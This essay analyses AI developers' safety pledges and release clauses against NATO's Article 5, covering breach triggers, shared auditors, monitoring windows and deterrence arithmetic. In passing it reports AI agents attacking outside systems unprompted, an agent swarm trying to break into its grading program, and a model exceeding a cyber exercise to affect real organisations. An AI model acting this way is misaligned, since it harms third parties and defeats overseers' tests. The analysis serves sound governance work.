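OpenAI's clause is in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

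Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ruled out training or releasing models above certain levels of capability without specified safeguards. A footnote in the 2024 version allowed the company to lower those safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same level without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

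Version 3.0, from February 2026, builds the exception into the structure of the policy. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the most demanding safeguards are in the second group. Anthropic still promises to delay its work, broadly when it believes both that it is leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The old footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards only if a rival did something dangerous, but now a rival may only need to be close behind.

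Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic adds that one company can't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against a determined government. OpenAI is concerned that its own safeguards reduce risk much less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

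This reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help making a nerve agent will look for the least guarded model, so if one of five developers drops its safeguards, the other four may protect few people by keeping theirs.

The argument for relaxing safeguards because a rival has done so is much weaker where the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model. Suppose a carelessly built model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a carefully built one has a 0.1 per cent chance. With one careless developer and four careful ones, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1.4 per cent, if the risks are independent. If the four careful developers become careless too, the chance rises to about 4.9 per cent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing its safeguards here, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition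 was met.

Article 5 obliges NATO allies to do more when one of them is attacked, whereas release clauses allow developers to do less when one of them lapses.

A closer legal precedent is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which lets countries suspend a treaty over another party's breach. It makes an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people, because prisoners and civilians would otherwise suffer for a breach they did not commit. Safeguards on AI models likewise mostly protect the public, who have no part in a rival developer's lapse.

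OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage, though perhaps not by much. If everyone's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and one developer dropped to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 without breaking that promise, and so could any other company with the same clause. The least careful developer would roughly set the standard for the industry. A developer might hesitate to weaken its safeguards first for fear of freeing its rivals to do the same, but the companies present these clauses as protection against an unfair burden, not as a threat.

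### The offers of 2026

During 2026 the companies' leaders and staff began to ask for collective restraint. In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research group on AI's effects on society, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. The institute wrote that Anthropic would be willing to pause if the other frontier developers did too. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it just let the least cautious developers catch up.

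If three developers each make an offer like this, promising to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep their word without ever pausing. Someone has to set a common starting date. The North Atlantic Treaty solved this with Article 11, which brought the treaty into force once most of the signatories had ratified it, including seven named in the text, so no country had to commit itself and then hope that the others would follow. The Anthropic Institute set no such terms, and nobody could sue Anthropic for withdrawing the offer.

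In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Constantin mentions among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter shows that many of the people who build these models would welcome limits, and a company might find it harder to break a pledge that its own engineers had demanded. But employees can't bind their employers, and the signatories did not ask developers to respond to one another's lapses.

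#### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive took up the letter's phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The swarm did little harm, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar one might be able to take over much of the internet.

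Amodei wrote that every frontier company should "act as if OAI-HF [the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident] had happened to them". This is about as close as any developer has come to Article 5's principle that an attack on one is an attack on all. But in the response he called for, each company would tighten its own safeguards, and none would have to help OpenAI or penalise it.

The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access much like that of employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and did so without waiting for anyone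 else. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began with four outside groups in November.

About ten days after the essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the United Nations Security Council. He called for global standards and said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. The two companies' leaders had therefore publicly agreed that the industry needed common limits, but neither had promised the other anything specific.

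#### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's new name for AI in general. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

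1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

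This is a sensible list, and the signatures of so many rivals give it some weight. It also provides a common standard for judging a lapse, which a sanction pledge would need. But every layer operates within a single company. If an auditor found that Meta had let its controls slip, the finding would go to Meta's board under the accord. Nobody would be required to tell Google or OpenAI, and neither company would be required to act.

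The accord is therefore closer to six parallel promises than to a mutual one. Its only mutual element is an agreement to meet regularly and develop standards, which is a little like the consultations under NATO's Article 4. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The lack of a penalty is a missed opportunity, because Nvidia signed the accord and could have enforced one by withholding the chips it supplies to much of the industry.

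#### Laws and limits

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) noted that the accord had encouraged steps like Anthropic's across the industry, but also called for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit both the pace of progress and the use of AI to build better AI. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The government could block risky training. This would give the rules an outside judge and a real consequence, but the state would enforce them instead of the developers enforcing them on one another.

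The same essay shows how narrow the June offer was. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. This doesn't strictly contradict an offer to pause if everyone else does, but it suggests that he doesn't expect everyone else to pause and would prefer a slower pace to a halt.

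On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

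Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. A similar worry led to the release clauses, but a shared rule is a better answer because it would restrain every company at once. A numerical limit could also make a good trigger, since a developer has either passed it or not. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

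### How close they come to Article 5

| Promise or proposal | Trigger | Required response | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help the rival | OpenAI, in practice | None stated |
| Pausing agreement in Alaga and Schuett (2023) | A model proves too dangerous in a test | All members pause similar work | Left open | Possible liability under contract |
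| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | A member learns of a flaw, threat or dangerous capability | Share the information | Each member | None announced |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | None, and OpenAI may relax its own safeguards | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic believes it leads and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | Anthropic delays its work | Anthropic | None |
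| Anthropic Institute's offer (June 2026) | Other frontier developers pause | Anthropic pauses | Not settled | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | None | The US government supports work on pacing tools | US government | None |
| Amodei's three-step plan (September 2026) | None | Companies admit evaluators, then agree on standards and limits | Companies, with government support | None stated |
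| White House Accord (September 2026) | A company's checks find a problem | That company fixes it | Its own board | None |
| Amodei's outline for a law (November 2026) | A company plans risky training or a much stronger model | Assess, test and sometimes wait | Government | Government can block training |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November 2026) | A developer reaches a capability limit | It shows adequate safeguards before going on | Not stated | Not stated |

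The pausing agreement comes closest to an obligation to respond, but nobody has signed it. Its collective pause is also designed for a danger and would be a poor response to a lapse. If everyone has to pause because one developer skips a test, the careful companies suffer as much as the careless one, and a company that had fallen behind might welcome the pause. A sanction pledge needs a response that hurts the offender more than the others.

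Of the documents that companies have signed, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the most mutual and the White House Accord has the most detailed safeguards. Developers could combine the two fairly easily by requiring each company's outside auditor to report serious failures to the other signatories, much as the mutual auditor would in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The signatories would then know about a lapse, but they would still have to agree on how to respond. No developer has yet promised to give up revenue, computing power or a partnership to penalise another.

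Developers would also have to deal with their release clauses. Suppose they signed a sanction pledge that defined a lapse as failing to keep one's own published safeguards, and then one developer dropped a safeguard and the others confirmed it. OpenAI could invoke its release clause and relax the same safeguard without committing a lapse, because its policy allows this. Other companies with similar clauses could do the same. A single proven breach could leave the members with very little to enforce, unless they had agreed to suspend their release clauses while they dealt with the offender.

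## What counts as a breach and who establishes it

A skipped safety test is usually harder to recognise than an armed attack, and a developer may not notice that one of its own safeguards has stopped working. A sanction pledge therefore needs a trigger that outsiders can observe and someone to confirm that it has happened.

### What an unclear threshold has cost NATO

NATO has a similar problem with cyberattacks and sabotage. In spring 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, a flood of internet traffic knocked out the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries. Estonia's defence minister acknowledged that NATO did not regard a cyberattack as clear military action, and the country did not invoke Article 5. Allied leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the article, and in 2021 that a series of smaller ones might too, but they have never said how much damage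 would be enough.

Attackers have done a lot of damage below that undefined level. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread to companies in several NATO countries and cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until the following February. In July 2022, Iranian hackers forced Albania to take many government services offline. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

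The allies also have to establish intent when they suspect sabotage. On 25 December 2024 a power cable and four telecommunications cables failed in the Gulf of Finland, and Finnish investigators suspected that the tanker Eagle S had dragged its anchor across them. Its officers denied doing so deliberately, and in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction. NATO had sent ships and aircraft to patrol the Baltic, which was sensible but did not penalise anyone for the damage.

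Some of this vagueness is deliberate. If the threshold were published, an attacker would know exactly how much it could do without provoking a response. But a vague threshold gives reluctant allies an excuse to do nothing, and developers that have invested in one another would often be reluctant. A company testing the limits of a vague pledge would probably weaken a safety test rather than abandon it, perhaps by running it with half the usual effort and calling the difference a technicality.

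### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | How clear it is | When it comes | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed test | Very clear, if members agree on a list and a deadline | Before release | Run a weak or outdated test |
| Failed test | Clear only if everyone accepts the pass mark | Before release, sometimes during training | Move the pass mark, or train the model to the test |
| Release without an agreed safeguard | Fairly clear | At release | Describe the release as internal or limited |
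| Incident with outside victims | The harm is clear, but the blame often isn't | After the harm | Blame a partner or a tester |
| Concealment of an incident | Clear once someone proves what the company knew | Often months later | Avoid looking for incidents |

A missed test is the easiest breach to establish, because the developer either ran the test by the deadline or didn't. But tests quickly become outdated. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were warning that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A developer could run last year's test on time, satisfy the pledge and learn almost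 nothing about its model, so members would have to keep replacing the tests on their list.

A failed test is a better warning of danger, but it isn't a lapse if the developer then does what it promised. Whether a model has failed also depends on a pass mark that people can dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If an evaluator with extensive private data can say only that a crossing was plausible, rivals will struggle to agree that one has happened.

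Developers can also move the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good scientific reasons for such a change, but under a sanction pledge it would be rewriting the rule others use to judge it. Members could prevent this by requiring one another's consent before a new threshold takes effect.

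Releasing a model without an agreed safeguard is the most direct kind of lapse. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, these filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Rivals could not have acted on a lapse that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could also have argued that letting contractors use a model isn't releasing it. A pledge should therefore specify who must never have access without the safeguard, rather than rely on the word "release".

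Incidents with outside victims are harder to ignore, but they come to light only after harm is done, and the blame may be unclear. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases. Members could reasonably blame either the developer for the model's behaviour or the institute for the set-up.

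Anthropic had a similar problem with four earlier incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests built by a partner. The partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress to treat the incidents as the result of this mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked that explanation back. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A developer facing a possible sanction would have an even stronger reason to offer the more innocent explanation first.

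Concealment deserves the harshest penalty, because a company can't conceal an incident by accident. But a poor search can easily look like concealment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and disclosed three break-ins in July. It found a fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A rival that had learned of the January incident first might have accused Anthropic of a cover-up.

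Members would therefore need a duty to search as well as to report, and a definition of what to report. Such definitions take time. The United States passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of which incidents count, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's June policy proposal.

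Developers would do best to use missed tests and missing safeguards as triggers, and to treat an incident only as a reason to investigate. Anthropic admitted several failings in its August report, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's summary, includes an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that expected a penalty for each admission would disclose much less.

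### Two kinds of mistake

Whoever applies these triggers can miss a breach, which lets a developer break its promise without consequence, or can rule that a member has committed a breach when it has not. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose the members carry out 100 reviews, and the developer has lapsed in 10 of them. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of real lapses but also wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the careful developers, they would find eight real lapses and nine false ones, so more than half of their findings would be wrong. Requiring a second, independent review to confirm each finding would reduce false findings from nine to about one, but increase missed lapses from two to between three and four.

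Rivals have motives both to find breaches that didn't happen and to overlook ones that did. A false finding could take a competitor's best model off the market for a month, or let the accusers invoke their own release clauses and drop an expensive safeguard. A company may overlook a real lapse because it owns shares in the offender, sells it computing power or has done the same thing itself. Google, for example, might be too lenient with Anthropic and too harsh on OpenAI even if nobody at Google lied about the evidence.

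Wrongly clearing a developer and wrongly finding it in breach both weaken deterrence. Developers have little reason to take precautions if they expect to escape punishment for a breach, or if they expect to be punished even when they are careful.

### Who could decide

The simplest arrangement lets each member decide for itself whether a breach has occurred, as members of the League of Nations did from 1921. No member can block another's decision, and one that is sure of the facts can act the same day. But each member can also reach the conclusion that suits it, and the offender may face a different verdict from each competitor.

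A vote would at least produce a common ruling. Suppose there are five members and the accused has no vote. Each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real lapse and a 20 per cent chance of seeing one that isn't there. If a conviction required all four votes, the members would almost never convict an innocent company, but they would catch a real lapse only 41 per cent of the time. If it required three, they would catch 82 per cent of real lapses and convict an innocent company about 3 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the members judge independently, which four companies that all want the fifth one's customers would not do.

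Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that in September Elon Musk called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults that outsiders would miss, so they could help gather evidence, but they shouldn't also judge whether a breach has occurred.

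#### What a shared auditor can see

A shared auditor would have less to gain from a verdict. Outsiders can also see more inside these companies than they could a year ago. Amodei also wanted incident reports from the evaluators promised in September, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

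*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report. METR had begun the work under older terms, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate to rule misalignment out. Members of a sanction pledge could do little with this verdict, because it doesn't establish that Anthropic's safeguards are adequate or that the company broke a promise.

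This is partly a problem with the science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An auditor can more easily check whether a filter was running on a given day, which is another reason to prefer narrow triggers.

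Auditors with deeper access may be unable to share the evidence behind their findings. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Under a sanction pledge, those developers would have to act on the auditor's findings. Google might have to cut off a valuable customer over a conclusion that the auditor could not fully explain. Competition law may also limit what a shared auditor can pass between rivals.

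METR is already close to being a shared auditor. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR is also one of the four groups in OpenAI's November pilot. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that OpenAI's pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. A mutual-assistance pledge would need the same minimum access at every company, or the most open member would face the most findings.

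*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point seems the most serious, because an auditor that can lose its access by reporting bad news has a reason to soften it. Members could partly solve this by treating the removal of an auditor as a breach in its own right.

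#### An independent body or a government

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body in September that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private organisation that most American stockbrokers must join. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and hears appeals.

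FINRA is probably the best precedent for judging a breach. A similar body for AI developers could see confidential evidence, rule on it and tell the other members only what they had to do. An appeal would give a wrongly accused developer some protection. But FINRA's power rests on a law that requires brokers to join. If AI developers could leave a voluntary body whenever they disliked a ruling, it would have trouble with its strongest members, as the League of Nations did.

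A government could compel every developer to take part, and it has classified intelligence and secure computers that no private auditor can match. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Much depends on their powers, though. Under OpenAI's June proposal, government evaluators would have to test a model before release but could not block the release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Anthropic's proposal eight days later would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. The annual private audits in OpenAI's plan would check each developer against its own framework, so a company with weak promises could pass easily.

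The most workable arrangement might be for embedded auditors to collect the evidence, an independent body to rule on it and a government agency to hear appeals. Members would still have a duty to respond, but they would no longer decide whether it applied. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. They need channels for reporting failed checks, and somebody has to make the company fix the problems.

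### Why a finding must come in time

These safeguards against error take time, and a late finding may be useless. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time there is when two governments, such as those of the United States and China, have agreed to pause frontier AI development. One starts about six months ahead, and each can observe the pause or secretly continue development.

Gan assigns illustrative values to the outcomes. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the technology is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one of them gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances while the other pauses gets 0.8 ×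 (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table shows each country's payoff in each case, before any deduction for monitoring.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The threat is believable in the example because racing gives that country 1.0 and waiting gives it only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. Keeping the agreement yields 2.5, so cheating is no better once *q* reaches about 32 per cent, which means monitors can miss two cheats in three and still deter cheating.

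But they must find the cheating within a response window, the time before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. In the model, they detect cheating at random times, at an average rate of *m* detections a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits *m* to about 0.056 detections a month, so the agreement works only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

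The window shrinks even if everyone complies, because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause and a secret programme could use it to catch up faster. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to overtake at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. If it began cheating at the end of the first year and monitors found out ten months later, it would already be ahead. The two sides can sustain cooperation only until about month 19, or about month 11 if they need two months to respond to a finding. A tribunal that took two months to rule would have the same effect.

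Gan assumes that every finding is true. Suppose instead that, in the example, a country that keeps the agreement has a 10 per cent chance that a false finding restarts the race. Its average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.35, and monitors have to catch about 39 per cent of cheats in time, rather than 32 per cent, to deter cheating.

Gan chose the values for illustration, so the dates can't be used to estimate how long a pledge among companies would last. The relationship between time and monitoring does apply to companies, and it makes a pledge harder to sustain among close competitors. If the weaker country has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, neither side would bear the cost of that much monitoring, though halving the cost would make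 an agreement possible again. Frontier developers are often at least this evenly matched. Embedded evaluators might help, since they can probably check a company's records more cheaply than inspectors can search a foreign country for hidden data centres.

The window could be much shorter for a skipped test. Suppose a company skips one to release its model two weeks before a rival, and those two weeks are enough to win the customers it wants. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, monitors would need to average about one finding every five or six weeks, so an annual audit would be far too slow. At the start of the governments' pause, the required rate was one every 31 months.

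In Gan's game, governments can respond to cheating only by racing again. This is much like using a release clause, and it achieves nothing once the cheat has won. Developers in a sanction pledge could still impose a fine or withhold computing power months after the breach, so a late finding would be useful as long as the offender had not by then become so strong that nobody dared to penalise it.

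## When a promised response deters a lapse

A company tempted to skip a safety test will weigh what it could gain against how the other developers might respond. A little algebra makes this comparison exact and helps show which part of a pledge is too weak.

### The condition

Suppose a lapse would earn a developer an amount *G*, perhaps from customers it wins by releasing a model early. The other members have probability *d* of detecting and confirming the lapse. If they confirm it, they carry out their promised response with probability *r*, and the response costs the developer *S*. On average, lapsing is worth *G* − *d* × *r* × *S* to the developer.

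Keeping the promise carries a risk too, because the members might make a false finding. If this happens to a careful developer with probability *f*, being careful costs it *f* × *r* × *S* on average. The developer does better by keeping its promise when the extra penalty it would expect from lapsing is larger than the gain:

(*d* − *f*) × *r* × *S* > *G*

In a hypothetical case, a lapse gains a company $2 billion, and the response would cost it $6 billion. The other members have a 50 per cent chance of catching a lapse and an 80 per cent chance of responding if they do, and they never make false findings. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × $6 billion = $2.4 billion, which is more than the company would gain, so the pledge deters the lapse.

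If careful developers face a 10 per cent chance of a false finding, the left side falls to (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.8 × $6 billion = $1.92 billion, and the company does better by lapsing. The penalty for a real lapse is unchanged, but the company gains less by being careful.

The members could fix this with any one of four quite small changes. Keeping the other figures the same, they could raise the chance of detection to 52 per cent, cut false findings to 8 per cent, raise the chance of a response to 84 per cent or increase the penalty to $6.3 billion.

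A bigger penalty increases what careful developers lose to false findings, although it looks like the easiest of these options because the members only have to write down a larger number. In the example, raising the penalty from $6 billion to $10 billion raises a careful developer's average loss from $480 million to $800 million, and it may decide not to join. The members therefore need accurate findings if they set heavy penalties.

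The formula also helps members choose how to review evidence. In the earlier example of 100 reviews, reviewers caught 80 per cent of lapses and wrongly accused 10 per cent of careful developers, a gap, *d* − *f*, of 70 percentage points. If two reviews must both find a lapse, those rates fall to 64 and 1 per cent, and the gap narrows to 63 points, which slightly weakens deterrence. To deter the same $2 billion lapse, the members would have to raise the penalty from about $3.6 billion to $4 billion. The higher penalty seems well worth it, because a careful developer's average loss would fall from about $290 million to $32 million.

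A penalty can't deter a company from a lapse it doesn't know about. Anthropic, for example, didn't notice for almost a year that its filters were not running on contractors' conversations. A penalty could still give the company a reason to check its filters more often.

The calculation also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to get caught. If its managers put the chance at 30 per cent when it is really higher, they will underestimate the expected penalty and may lapse anyway. Members should therefore publicise their ability to detect lapses, even if they keep some methods secret.

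A lapse is hardest to deter when the expected gain is very large. A company can't lose more than it has, so no fine will deter it if it expects to gain more from a lapse than the whole company is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses the extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage" that would let whoever controlled the most advanced AI dominate everyone else. A developer with that advantage could ignore the pledge, because nobody could penalise it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, but a developer that believes it would is very hard to deter.

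### Why anyone would believe the promise

Members respond only after a lapse has happened, and responding costs them money. Their promise to respond is a credible commitment, one that others believe, if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a cloud company would lose $1 billion by cutting off an offender and thinks that discouraging future lapses is worth $200 million. It will cut the offender off only if breaking its promise would cost more than $800 million. If it would cost less, the offender can predict that the company will find an excuse.

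In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can make their threats more believable by giving up the freedom to back down. One of his examples was the American garrison in West Berlin, the kind of force strategists call a tripwire. It was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but like the other American troops in Europe, it would have drawn the United States into any war.

More recently, Reiter (2025) has argued that states don't station small forces abroad to bind themselves in this way, and that the United States didn't do so even in the standard example, the troops it sent to Europe during the Cold War. Governments do not trust tripwires to deter an attacker, and they withdraw troops that they fear could drag them into an unwanted war.

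Korea offers some support for this view. According to War on the Rocks' *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, early reports of American casualties in 1950 did not discourage Stalin, who urged North Korea to conquer the South before more Americans could arrive. The article concludes that small forces deter little but larger ones can be effective. A larger force can change who wins, so it deters even an attacker who doubts that reinforcements will come.

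#### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show they mean what they promise. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a promise so publicly that voters would punish them for breaking it. Or they can sink costs by paying now for something they would not bother with if they were bluffing, such as mobilising troops.

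In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by sinking costs or by tying their hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has sunk costs can still back down in a crisis, because the money is gone either way. Tying hands adds a penalty for backing down, which makes the threat stronger but a fight harder to avoid.

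Both methods would work for developers. A company could sink costs by spending $100 million on an enforcement team, which would suggest that it took the pledge seriously. But if it later had to choose between cutting off a valuable customer and breaking its promise, that spending would give it no reason to keep the promise, while a contract that made it pay $900 million for failing to act would give it one.

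Fearon admits that real leaders do bluff, which his model doesn't explain. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers one explanation. Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war, so it sinks costs and ties hands at once. Bluffing is possible in Slantchev's model, which includes both effects. Similarly, a cloud company that lined up replacement customers would spend money and make it cheaper to cut off an offender, but the other members shouldn't treat this preparation as proof that it would act.

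Signing a treaty can signal what a government intends and put its reputation at stake. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research institute, notes that scholars usually expect formal alliances to be more believable than informal ones because members give up more independence, do more work to coordinate their forces and damage their reputations more if they break their word.

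These costs are often small, though. Only 10 to 15 per cent of existing alliances require any peacetime activity, according to *Five questions on defense cooperation agreements* from IGCC, a University of California research institute. Most of the others lie dormant unless somebody attacks. NATO is unusual in how much its members do together, and a developers' pledge that consisted only of signatures would be more like the dormant alliances.

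#### Money deposited in advance

Developers could back their pledge by depositing money, much as NATO members station soldiers in one another's countries. Builders often do something similar with a performance bond, which pays the customer if they fail to finish the work.

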